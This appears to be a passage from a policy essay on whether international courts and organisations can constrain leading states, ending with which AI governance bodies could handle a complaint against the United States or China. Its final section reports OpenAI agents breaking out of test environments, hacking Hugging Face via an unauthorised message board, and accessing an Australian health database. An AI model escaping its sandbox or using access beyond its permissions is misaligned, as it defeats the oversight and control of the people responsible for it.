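| State | What it lost | What it did |
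|---|---|---|
| France | Islets near Jersey, to Britain, 1953 | Complied |
| France | An interim order to stop nuclear tests, 1973 | Kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, then stopped |
| United States | A trade case over lamb imports, 2001 | Complied |
| Russia | A case over the bond for a Japanese fishing boat, 2007 | Released the boat for less than half the bond |
| Russia | An order to free a Greenpeace ship and its crew, 2013 | Rejected the order but freed them within months |
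| India | Most of a disputed area of sea, to Bangladesh, 2014 | Complied |

Most of these disputes were small. The Greenpeace case is more interesting, because Russia refused to take part and President Vladimir Putin insisted that he had freed the crew under Russian law. He may have freed them mainly because Russia was about to host the Winter Olympics. A tribunal later awarded the Netherlands €5.4 million. In 2019, three years after Allison wrote that Russia had refused to pay, Russia agreed to pay about half, without admitting that it had to.

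India's loss was larger. It and Bangladesh disputed 25,602 square kilometres of the Bay of Bengal, where both hoped to find gas. India had kept its quarrels with its neighbours out of the regional organisation, but it accepted this ruling at once. Although India got the smaller share, it still gained something, because a settled border allowed companies to drill on both sides.

Allison's argument depends on the words "in their view". If a great power obeys a ruling, he can reply that it must not have thought its security was at stake, so no case could prove him wrong. Without those words, the claim is false. The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that the more a great power cares about the subject, the less likely it is to obey. Koh would probably accept that, since he called the record mixed and conceded that great powers claim a right to break the law when their vital interests are involved.

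The French tests are the hardest case for Allison, since nuclear weapons were central to French security. France had refused to appear, and it withdrew from compulsory jurisdiction in January 1974. But it was ready to move its tests underground, so it could stop the atmospheric tests that Australia and New Zealand had complained about and still develop its weapons. A leading state may accept a ruling more readily when it has another way to get what it needs.

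Even when a ruling has some effect, a leading state may also respond by leaving the treaty that let the court hear the case, which can prevent the court from hearing the next complaint. The United States left a protocol on consular disputes in 2005, the year after losing a case to Mexico about Mexicans on death row. In 2018 it ended a 1955 treaty with Iran on the day the ICJ issued an interim order against it under that treaty.

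### Nigeria gives up Bakassi

Nigeria is much more powerful than any of its neighbours, but it gave up the Bakassi peninsula, territory it cared about. The peninsula lies on the Gulf of Guinea at the border between Nigeria and Cameroon, near oil, gas and rich fishing grounds. Most of its inhabitants considered themselves Nigerian, but a 1913 treaty between Britain and Germany, the colonial powers at the time, had put it on the Cameroonian side. Nigerian troops moved in during the winter of 1993 to 1994, and Cameroon sued at the ICJ.

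On 10 October 2002 the Court ruled that Bakassi belonged to Cameroon. Nigeria's government at first attacked the decision, complaining that the British, French and German judges had ruled on their own countries' actions as colonial powers. Yet Nigeria withdrew its army in 2006 and handed over the last part of the peninsula in 2008.

In September 2002, before the judgment, the UN secretary general, Kofi Annan, brought presidents Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria and Paul Biya of Cameroon together in Paris, where both promised to respect the result. In November they agreed to set up the Cameroon-Nigeria Mixed Commission, chaired by a UN official. It divided the ruling into practical jobs, such as marking the border and moving officials out of villages awarded to the other country. *Pacific Settlement of Border Disputes* (Issaka and Ngandu, 2008) reports that around Lake Chad, Nigeria gave up thirty-three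 villages and Cameroon let it keep two of them.

Bakassi itself took longer to settle. In June 2006 the presidents met Annan at Greentree, an estate near New York, and signed the *Agreement between the Republic of Cameroon and the Federal Republic of Nigeria* (2006). Nigeria recognised Cameroon's sovereignty and promised to withdraw its troops within sixty days, or ninety if the secretary general allowed it. It could keep its police and civil administration in part of the peninsula for two more years. For five years after that, Cameroon would let Nigerian officials visit and would not apply its customs or immigration laws to Nigerian residents returning from Nigeria. Cameroon also promised not to force Nigerians to leave or to change their nationality.

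The United States, Britain, France and Germany witnessed the agreement. They sat with the UN and the two parties on a committee that monitored the withdrawal and settled disagreements about it. Issaka and Ngandu report that France and Britain in particular kept up the pressure. Nigeria had another reason to want their goodwill, since Western governments had agreed in 2005 to write off about $18 billion of its debt.

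The slow handover probably helped Obasanjo too. Opponents in Nigeria challenged the agreement in court, and senior officers disliked it, but he could point to a gradual withdrawal and to written protection for the people who stayed. That protection was imperfect, and Issaka and Ngandu recorded complaints of violence by Cameroonian police and of slow progress on the schools and roads that Cameroon had promised. Marking the border took much longer than handing over the peninsula. UNOWAS, the UN's office for West Africa, reported that the two sides still disagreed about three areas when the commission was aiming to finish by the end of 2025.

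Nigeria's withdrawal is good evidence that a leading state will sometimes obey a ruling when it has a lot to lose. The regional organisations had little part in it. But stronger governments were pressing Nigeria to withdraw, as in the Suez war, and nobody could do that to the United States or China.

### Britain and the Chagos Islands

Britain separated the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. It did so because the United States wanted a military base on Diego Garcia, the largest island. About 1,360 people had to leave Diego Garcia, according to Infobae's *Por qué el Reino Unido resolvió entregar las Islas Chagos a Mauricio* (2026).

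In 2015 a law of the sea tribunal found that Britain should have consulted Mauritius before creating a protected marine area around the islands. Allison wrote that Britain had disregarded this ruling, because the protected area still existed. Koh replied that the tribunal had required Britain to consult Mauritius, not to abolish the protected area. The Inquirer notes that Britain quickly offered talks.

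The larger question was who owned the islands. Britain would not consent to a case about that, so in 2017 the General Assembly asked the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which needs no state's consent but does not bind anyone. In February 2019 the judges advised that the separation had been unlawful and that Britain should end its administration as rapidly as possible. The Assembly then voted 116 to 6 to give Britain six months to leave. Britain did not leave by the deadline and described the opinion as advisory.

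The opinion had an effect anyway. In 2021 another law of the sea tribunal relied on it in a case between Mauritius and the Maldives, and treated Mauritius's ownership as settled. British officials began to worry about a binding ruling against Britain. According to E-International Relations' *Chagos Deal Is Done* (2025), they feared that the base's satellite communications depended on a UN body that allocates radio frequencies, that aircraft might face problems under aviation rules, and that contractors might refuse to work there. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty recognising Mauritian sovereignty, under which Britain would keep the base for 99 years and pay Mauritius an average of about £101 million a year.

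British opponents of the treaty said the government had exaggerated the legal danger and was paying to give away its own territory. Some Chagossians objected because neither Britain nor Mauritius had given them a say. The United States supported the deal at first, but in January 2026 President Trump called it an act of great stupidity. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) connects his change of mind to quarrels over Greenland and to Britain's refusal to let the United States attack Iran from the island.

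The British Parliament did not pass the law needed to carry out the treaty. *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos Islands* (Melley, 2026) reports that the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said in September that Britain "can't go ahead without American support". The treaty was still unratified on 6 November, when The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026) reported that the British and Mauritian prime ministers, Andy Burnham and Navin Ramgoolam, had agreed to draw up a shared plan by the end of the year.

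An unenforceable opinion helped persuade a permanent member to give up territory, mainly because it put at risk the everyday services that the base needed. But the United States, which was never a party to the dispute, has been able to delay the settlement without answering to any court.

### Letting the winner retaliate

The WTO's members tried to enforce rulings by letting the winner of a case penalise the loser. The loser normally gets a limited time to change its policy. If it does not, the winner may ask for permission to withdraw trade benefits worth about as much as the harm it suffers, usually by raising tariffs, which is known as authorised retaliation. Arbitrators set the amount if the two sides disagree. The loser cannot block permission alone, just as it cannot block a ruling alone. Two cases that the United States lost show how much the effect of retaliation depends on which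 state retaliates.

In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The European Union and seven other members complained, and in November 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body, which still had judges then, ruled against the United States. WTO rules let the EU retaliate more quickly against emergency tariffs like these, and it had already listed about $2.2 billion worth of American goods on which it would raise duties within weeks. The duties would have come to less than $2.2 billion, though news reports often gave that figure as the penalty.

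Bush lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December, before the EU retaliated. The goods on the EU's list were worth only about 0.02 per cent of American output that year, but the choice of goods mattered more than their total value. The EU had picked products such as Florida citrus fruit and textiles from the Carolinas, and Bush faced an election in eleven months. Bush said that the tariffs had done their job by giving steel companies time to reorganise. American manufacturers that bought steel had also been complaining about the price. The EU's threat was one of several reasons for lifting the tariffs, but it explains the timing best.

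Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, won its case but got much less from it. Online betting companies had become important employers there, and American laws kept them from taking bets from the United States. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that a country could restrict gambling to protect public morals. But it found that the United States had not shown that it applied the same rules to American companies taking remote bets on horse races, and Congress did not change the law after the ruling.

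Antigua asked for permission to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. The United States argued for $500,000, and in December 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million. That was between 1 and 2 per cent of Antigua's annual output, and less than the United States produced in a minute. Tariffs on American goods would mostly have raised prices for Antiguans, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend its protection of American copyrights, patents and trademarks instead. Antigua considered selling American films and music without paying the owners, but never did. The United States withdrew its promise to open its gambling market and compensated several larger members. Antigua was still asking for a settlement in 2018.

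Brazil, a much larger country, had more success with the same threat. After winning a case against American cotton subsidies, it got permission to impose several hundred million dollars a year in retaliation, partly against patents and copyrights. In 2010 the United States agreed to pay $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers while it kept most of its subsidies. The two countries ended the dispute in 2014 with a final American payment of $300 million, but without the change in policy that the judges had called for.

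Equal rights to retaliate therefore work best for members with large markets. In 2002 Mexico proposed letting the winner of a dispute sell its right to retaliate, so that a country like Antigua could transfer it to a member that the United States would take seriously. The other members worried that this would turn a dispute between two states into a wider trade war, and they never adopted the idea.

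The same problem would arise with AI. Few countries acting alone could hurt the United States or China by raising tariffs, but the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make equipment and chips that AI companies need. A penalty imposed by several of these suppliers together would be much harder to ignore, but it would also be expensive for them, and most depend on American military protection.

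### What compliance rates can show

Koh wrote that losing members had complied with WTO rulings in 90 per cent of cases, though he gave no source. The lawyer Colter Paulson examined fourteen final ICJ judgments issued after the Nicaragua case and found serious shortcomings in compliance with five. Aloysius Llamzon, whom The National Interest quotes, studied the Court's recent decisions and concluded that almost all had achieved "substantial, albeit imperfect, compliance".

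These figures are weak evidence of how a leading state would treat a ruling in a case it never wanted in court. Governments often accept a court's jurisdiction where they expect they could accept losing. Suppose a leading state faces twenty complaints. It lets a court hear ten of them, loses them all and obeys nine of the rulings, so its compliance rate is 90 per cent. It keeps the other ten out of court because it would not obey those rulings. If the court could hear all twenty and the state lost them all, the rate would fall to 45 per cent, even though the state's attitude had not changed.

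Tumonis (2014) similarly warns against taking a few successful courts in particular fields or regions as proof that international courts in general hold great promise. The European Court of Justice, for example, works among states that have tied their economies and legal systems together.

Compliance with ICJ rulings seems to depend heavily on how the case reached the court. Eric Posner and John Yoo reported in 2005 that states had complied in about 86 per cent of cases when both sides had agreed to bring the dispute. The rate was about 60 per cent when jurisdiction came from a treaty and 40 per cent when it came from standing declarations like the one Nicaragua used. The groups were small, so a few cases could change the percentages considerably. Posner and Yoo concluded that international courts do best when they depend on the consent of the parties. Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter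 replied that a court that hears only disputes both sides want settled will have a high compliance rate but may change very little.

Selection can also make courts look less effective than they are. A government that expects to lose, and would obey, has good reason to settle before the judgment, and nobody counts its case as compliance. The disputes that reach judgment are more likely to be the bitter ones.

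Researchers also have to decide what counts as obedience. They would count Nicaragua as a success for the ICJ if they accepted the Inquirer's view of it, but as a failure if they looked only at whether the United States paid the reparation it owed. There are so few judgments against leading states that classifying one or two differently can change the overall result.

Bakassi is valuable evidence because selection does not explain it well. Nigeria did not agree to bring the dispute to court. Cameroon accepted the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction in March 1994 and sued the same month, relying on a declaration Nigeria had made in 1965. Nigeria raised eight objections but failed to stop the case. While the case was pending, it rewrote its declaration so that no other state could surprise it in the same way. The court then awarded the peninsula to Cameroon, and Nigeria gave it up with outside help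 and pressure.

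## Keeping the organisation's other work going

A dispute with a leading state can stop work that has nothing to do with the complaint. Other members may refuse to attend meetings that the accused state chairs, or any meeting with its officials. The accused state may stop paying its dues, or hold up the budget and senior appointments until it gets concessions.

The Council of Europe, which runs the European Court of Human Rights, had this problem after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Its parliamentary assembly suspended the Russian delegates' right to vote, and they stopped attending. In 2017 Russia also stopped paying its contribution of about €33 million a year, which left a shortfall in the budget for unrelated work, from prison inspections to standards for medicines. In 2019 the assembly changed its rules to let the Russians vote again, and Russia resumed its payments. Ukraine's delegates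 said that Russia had bought its way back, while supporters of the deal said that Russians would lose access to the Court if their country left.

### The Arctic Council after 2022

Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States set up the Arctic Council in 1996 to cooperate on the environment and development of the far north, but left military security out of its mandate. Six Indigenous organisations also take part. Russia is the leading state by geography, with more than half the Arctic coastline and about half the region's people, according to Kommersant's *Семь бед, один совет* (2026).

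Russia held the rotating chair of the Arctic Council when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. On 3 March the other seven members stopped taking part. Balton and Haig (2026) point out in *Revitalizing the Arctic Council* that the seven could not expel Russia because the council decides everything by consensus of all eight members. Russia went ahead with its programme and held about 100 events, with guests from countries such as China, India and Brazil.

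In June 2022 the other seven Arctic Council states resumed work on projects that didn't involve Russia (The Business Standard, *Arctic Council countries to resume limited work excluding Russia*). About 60 per cent of the council's projects could continue without Russia. Norway was due to take over the chair in May 2023, and its diplomats had quietly settled the details with Moscow. Russia handed over the chair at an online meeting of all eight states and the Indigenous organisations, and the members issued a common statement (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Norway takes over as Chair of the Arctic Council*, 2023).

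That August all eight members agreed that the working groups, the teams of experts who do most of the council's work, could take decisions by exchanging documents. This allowed the council to publish finished research, close projects and start new ones again, though a blog post from the Wilson Center, an American research institute, acknowledged that the change might look like a minor administrative matter. In February 2024 the members agreed that the groups could also meet online, according to IASC's *Arctic Council advances resumption of project level work*. At about the same time Russia suspended its payments to the council until "full-fledged work" resumed, High North News reported.

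Working in writing and online required only a small concession from each side. Western governments could say that their ministers and senior officials had no dealings with Russia in the council, while Russia kept its seat and its power to block decisions. Russia used that power in 2025 to stop a search and rescue workshop that the Netherlands had offered to host. Even so, when Denmark took over the chair that May, the council approved a programme of 41 projects and announced its first new projects since the invasion.

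The council has still lost a great deal. Ministers no longer meet, and neither do the senior officials who used to gather two or three times a year to direct the working groups. Experts are spread across so many time zones that they can talk online for only a few hours before some have to work at night, and participants in remote villages often have poor connections. Funding cuts have also weakened the secretariat, which used to keep observer states and organisations involved.

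The scientific loss may be the most serious. Balton and Haig warn that researchers cannot reliably track changes in the Arctic climate without measurements from Siberia and the seas north of it, and that satellites only partly replace these measurements. In 2024 Efrén López-Blanco and colleagues tested how well a network of Arctic research stations represented the whole region. For some measures, leaving out the Russian stations biased the results by as much as the change scientists expect from global warming by 2100. The general breakdown of scientific ties with Russia would have caused some of this loss even if the council had kept meeting.

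Balton and Haig want the working groups to meet in person again. Western governments have resisted because they think it would look like a return to normal relations while Russia is still fighting in Ukraine. Yet they meet Russian officials at the UN, and the ten parties to a fisheries agreement for the central Arctic Ocean, including Russia, have met in person every year since it took effect in 2021. A meeting of technical experts would be a small step compared with these.

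Russia's senior Arctic official, Vladislav Maslennikov, has compared the council to a car rusting in a garage, though he said its members were managing to keep it going, according to Vedomosti's *МИД описал позицию стран НАТО по работе в Арктическом совете с Россией* (2026). The state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Not Seeking to Replace Arctic Council With Other Platforms* (2026) reported that he has also denied that Russia wants to replace the council. He blames the Western members for the freeze. They imposed it in response to Russia's invasion, and Russia's refusal to pay has not helped.

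### The dispute over Greenland

Two other members of the Arctic Council, the United States and Denmark, came into conflict in 2025 and 2026. President Trump demanded control of Greenland, an autonomous territory of Denmark, and threatened to take it by force if necessary. *The Greenland-USA Conflict* (Jonassen, 2026) reports that Denmark and other European NATO members sent troops there, partly to deter an American attack. In January 2026 the United States, Denmark and Greenland agreed to set up a working group of their own, according to Gulf News' *Don't want to be owned by US*.

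In September the three governments published an agreement that lets the United States expand its existing base and open two new defence areas. It also gives Washington a say when countries outside NATO and the European Union want to invest or station forces in Greenland. Balton, a former US official, told Jonassen that the United States could have done all this under a 1951 agreement.

The Arctic Council's mandate kept it out of the dispute, and its working groups carried on under a Danish chair. This worked much better than the exclusion of "contentious issues" in South Asia, perhaps because Denmark had powerful allies and could negotiate directly with Washington. But the council's political meetings had already stopped over Ukraine, so a second dispute had little left to disrupt.

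American policy affected the council more directly in May 2025, when the United States objected to any mention of "climate change" in the statement marking the change of chair. The Greenland agreement has not repaired relations either. Zhu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) reported for the Chinese state news agency, in *Transatlantic divides over security, development, climate emerge at Arctic assembly*, that Greenlandic and Canadian ministers were still stressing their sovereignty in October.

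### Expulsion and budget deadlock in Europe

The Council of Europe, unlike the Arctic Council, had a way to remove Russia. Its statute lets a committee of member governments end the membership of a state that seriously violates the Council's principles. The committee did so on 16 March 2022, a day after Russia announced it was leaving. The other 46 members made up for Russia's lost contributions.

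Russia remained bound by the European Convention on Human Rights for another six months, until 16 September 2022. The Court can therefore still decide complaints about anything Russia did up to that date, when about 17,000 were waiting. In July 2025 it found Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine and for the shooting down of a Malaysian airliner in 2014. Russia refuses to carry out these judgments.

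The Court has no power over what Russia did later, so it cannot examine, for example, the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in a Russian prison in February 2024. Russia had often failed to change its laws after losing a case, but before 2022 it had usually paid the compensation the Court ordered, so its citizens lost something of value.

The OSCE kept Russia as a member. All 57 members must agree on its budget. They agreed on about €138 million for 2021, but failed to agree on a budget for any of the next four years. Russia was the main obstacle, though the conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan also caused delays. The staff kept working on temporary allotments based on the 2021 figure. Prices in Austria, where the OSCE has its headquarters, rose by about a fifth between 2021 and 2024, so the same money bought about a sixth less.

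States also used appointments as leverage. Russia blocked Estonia from chairing the OSCE in 2024, and the members settled on Malta only weeks before the year began. Four senior posts, including the secretary general's, were empty from September to December 2024.

Russia ended the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine and also refused to extend the mandate of a separate project office in Kyiv. The secretariat got around this veto in November 2022 by starting a new support programme there, which was funded by voluntary donations and so did not need Russia's agreement. Donations can save a particular project, but they give donors more control over what the organisation does, and donors can stop paying.

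Governments that wanted to keep Russia in the OSCE hoped to preserve a channel to Moscow and a body that might one day monitor a ceasefire. That is a reasonable aim, and it need not have stopped the organisation from passing a budget. The deadlock arose because every member can veto routine spending. The Council of Europe adopts its budget by a two-thirds majority, so it could have kept passing budgets even if Russia had stayed.

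### What happens when the leading state leaves

A leading state may also leave the organisation, as Japan did after the League's report on Manchuria. *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) collects 115 cases from 1945 to 2020 in which the United States withdrew from an international organisation or agreement. These include formal exits and cases in which it cut off all its funding or failed to ratify an agreement it had signed.

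He compared each institution's ten years before the withdrawal with the ten years after, or used a shorter period if the case was recent. He called an institution resilient if it kept its other members, those members stood by its rules or filled the gap in its budget, and regular meetings continued. A decline in any of these counted as decay. About 65 per cent of the institutions were resilient. The paper gives the number as 75, but its separate figures, 40 of 50 withdrawals from organisations and 36 of 65 from agreements, add up to 76.

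Heinkelmann-Wild then used a regression to see which features went with resilience.

| Feature of the institution | Change in the probability of resilience |
|---|---|
| One-unit rise on an index of institutional strength | Up 38 percentage points |
| It deals with human rights | Up 28 points |
| Each additional major power taking part | Up 2.5 points |
| The United States is essential to its task or tries to undermine it | Down 29 points |

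The index covers features such as precise rules, a large independent secretariat, and the authority to monitor members and settle disputes. Having one major power as a member makes little difference, but an institution may have many.

The last row needs some caution because Heinkelmann-Wild judged whether the United States was essential from newspapers, think-tank reports and scholarship, and it would have been hard to keep the institution's later fortunes from influencing that judgement. Heinkelmann-Wild's unpublished book manuscript, also called *After Exit*, puts more weight on people than on design, arguing that institutions survived when their own staff and other Western governments took the lead.

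In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied withdrawals by any state and found that about one in six was followed by the organisation's death. They count an organisation as dead when it has fewer than three members, loses its secretariat or goes ten years without a full meeting. Their published article, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), gives a lower figure of about one in eight (13 per cent).

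These figures do not show that withdrawals cause organisations to die. About a quarter of the 532 organisations in the published study died at some point, and a withdrawal came before only 7 per cent of those deaths. The United States left twelve organisations between 1919 and 2011. None of them died, and it later rejoined six.

The early paper also found that organisations were much less likely to die after their region's leading state had left, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. In the 39 cases it covers, no organisation died that same year. Fewer than 1 per cent of organisations die in any given year, so no deaths would be expected among 39 even if the departure had no effect.

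The published article reports a similar result for economically powerful members. It also finds that an organisation's risk of death is roughly five times the usual level in the year after a founding member leaves, although this too must be based on only a few deaths. The two results have opposite implications for the United States, which is economically powerful and helped found many of the organisations it has left.

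The UN Industrial Development Organization is an example of how an exit can lead to reform. In 1995 the United States announced that it would leave, and the organisation lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of these reforms. Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. But the reforms did not end doubts about the organisation. The United States never returned, Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries, including Denmark, followed over the next five years.

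The International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that mined the ore used to make aluminium, closed within a few years after Australia announced in 1991 that it would leave. Other members had also left, and many governments were losing faith in controls on commodity prices, but the association could do little without Australia, the largest producer, which mined 30 per cent of the world's bauxite.

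### The American withdrawals of 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, about half of them connected with the UN. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) argues that the list is less drastic than it looks. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of those are on the list, such as the ones for tropical timber and for lead and zinc. Trump kept the American seats at the UN and the World Bank, where the United States has unusual power. A few of the listed bodies have no member states, so there is no membership to give up. One is the United Nations University, which published the analysis.

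But counting only formal organisations understates the change, because the list also includes the UN's climate treaty. Heinkelmann-Wild's results give more reason to worry about that treaty than about the timber organisation, because agreements survived American withdrawal less often than organisations did. The United States is also the world's second-largest emitter of carbon dioxide. However, he notes that the remaining members strengthened the Paris climate agreement the first time Trump withdrew from it.

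The World Health Organization (WHO) was not among the 66, because Trump had already given notice of withdrawal in January 2025. The United States, for years its largest donor, left a year later. WHO members agreed to raise their regular dues by 20 per cent, but they still had to cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. The organisation also planned to reduce its staff by almost a quarter. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas would count the WHO as alive. By Heinkelmann-Wild's stricter test it would probably be in decay, because the other members did not fully replace the US funding.

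In May 2025 the remaining governments adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that those governments might not have reached it if the United States had still been involved. That is possible, but American negotiators had taken part for most of the three years of talks, so their absence at the end cannot explain the whole result.

The United States is also due to leave the UN's cultural organisation, UNESCO, on 31 December 2026. It has left twice before, and rejoined in 2003 and 2023. It now supplies about 8 per cent of UNESCO's budget, much less than it once did, so the loss should be easier to absorb. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that about half of the states that leave an international organisation later return. A new American government could therefore reverse some of these decisions, or the current one could change its mind before the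 notice periods end.

A state can also damage an organisation by staying in it without paying. The United States is supposed to provide 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget. In February 2026 UN officials said it owed that budget about $2.2 billion, over 90 per cent of what all members owed. The United States kept its veto in the Security Council and its vote in the General Assembly.

### Choosing between deadlock and departure

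Members often have to decide how much to concede to keep a leading state from leaving. By von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's count, states carry out only about one in ten of their threats to leave, and a threat may be a request to negotiate. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail. The other members agreed to changes that lowered American costs, and the United States stayed. But governments also learn from concessions that threats work. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend that organisations regularly review their rules with all members, so that a government can raise a grievance without threatening to leave.

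If talks fail, the members need to know which parts of their work depend on the leading state. The European Court could judge Russia's past conduct without Russia, whereas Arctic scientists have no good substitute for Siberian data. A body overseeing frontier AI would resemble the bauxite association if the United States or China left, because much of what it was meant to oversee would be outside it. The other members could still share research and set rules for their own markets, but their inspectors would lose the right to enter the departing state's laboratories.

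That gives the members of such a body a strong reason to keep both states in, even if this causes some deadlock. They can limit the effects of deadlock when they write the treaty. If a large majority can pass the budget and fill senior posts, a state that blocks one investigation cannot also stop staff from being paid. A notice period for withdrawal gives members time to negotiate and to replace lost money. The treaty can also hold a departing state responsible for what it did before it left, as the European human rights convention does.

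## What existing AI bodies could do about the United States or China

On 23 September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an AI agent from the American company OpenAI had accessed a government database of health statistics. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

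Suppose Australia had wanted to accuse the United States of failing to control its companies. A state is not automatically responsible for a private company's actions, but in its 1949 ruling on the mines off Albania, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate another state's rights. Australia would have had to show what American officials knew about work inside a private laboratory. It could not easily have brought the case to the ICJ, because the United States no longer accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. It could have gone to the UN Security Council, but the United States has a veto there.

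Several newer bodies deal only with AI. None of them can order a state to do anything, and only the Council of Europe's AI convention has a clause on disputes between its members.

| Body | United States | China | What could happen to a complaint against a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Voted against appointing it; two American experts | Voted for it; two Chinese experts | Experts could describe the evidence in a report |
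| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | May attend | May attend | The complainant could make a speech |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Outside | Founder | China's 2025 proposal had no complaints procedure |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Signed but not ratified | Outside | Other members could help the two sides negotiate |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Founding member | Outside | Institutes could compare test results |

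### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, without a vote. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments. The secretary general, António Guterres, chose them from more than 2,600 candidates and sent the Assembly a single list. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted against the list with it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026).

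The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said the UN had neither the authority nor the expertise for such a panel. AP reported that she also complained that Guterres had not been transparent about how he chose the members, and said the United States would not give authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, as did Russia and China. Since no state has a veto in the Assembly, the United States could not block the appointments as it has at the WTO.

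The panel reviews existing research and publishes a report every year. It has no inspectors and cannot demand a company's records. Even so, in September it published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, describing how the OpenAI agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. That put an accident at a leading American company before every UN member without American consent. The panel would have much less information if a company kept an accident secret.

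A complaint about a danger that has not yet caused harm would be harder still. When the panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, it warned that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI but may get it too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs it, said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. A state that wanted a rival to stop training a model would have to prove a risk that experts cannot measure well.

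Governments have already questioned the panel's independence. Ukraine abstained in February because it objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain asked the members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. Such rules would matter most if the panel had to describe an accident in a panel member's own country. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a group of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such a body needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy to keep its authority.

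Leading states have some influence over the panel through money and appointments. Its staff come from three existing UN bodies, and the Assembly gave it no new budget. When a journalist asked Guterres how a UN that was running out of money would pay for it, he said he was sure of finding funds, according to a United Nations transcript. The present members' terms end in February 2029. If the Assembly keeps the same procedure, the next secretary general will propose their successors. The United States and China have no veto over the panel, but as permanent members of the Security Council, each can veto a candidate for secretary general. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of secretary general critical for the UN's work on AI.

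### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Assembly created the Global Dialogue when it created the panel. All UN members may take part, and companies, academics and campaign groups can register to attend. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second is due in New York in 2027. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, write a summary of what participants say.

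After the New York session, the co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings" about AI governance, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology. Australia could describe the OpenAI incident at a session, and the United States could reply, say nothing or stay away, but nobody would be responsible for deciding who was right.

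Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, considers binding global rules essentially unachievable in the present political climate. In July the agency launched a commission to widen access to AI, but the commission cannot make rules. Its more than forty members include executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Neither the American nor the Chinese government joined.

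The telecommunications agency's officials have more hope for technical standards, such as agreed methods for testing models. A Chinese state-backed research academy leads much of that work, while Stokel-Walker quotes a Western expert who complained that Western executives no longer know what the agency is. Standards are voluntary, but whoever writes a safety test helps decide what counts as unsafe. A leading state could therefore influence the result of a dispute long before anyone makes a complaint.

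### China's organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published an AI plan that included countering Chinese influence in international bodies. China said the organisation would share technology, help developing countries build their own AI industries and bring national rules and standards closer together. The proposal did not provide for inspections, penalties or complaints.

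That could still be valuable to a country that has few chips and engineers. But a member that joined to get Chinese models and training would risk losing them if it accused China of unsafe conduct. China would also host the staff. Egypt did the same for the Arab League, and the League's Council never found against Egypt in those years. If a member complained about the United States, no American official or company would be there to answer the complaint or provide evidence.

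### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. It aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and countries outside Europe can join. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. China has not signed. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members. It binds only those that ratify it, and the United States, which signed under President Joe Biden, has not done so.

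Article 29 covers disputes about what the treaty means or how a state applies it. The states involved must try to settle them through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, including the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the treaty's members. The Conference can make recommendations and help the states reach a friendly settlement. Neither side can take the other to a court or an arbitrator without the other's new consent, so a leading state could keep a dispute in negotiation indefinitely.

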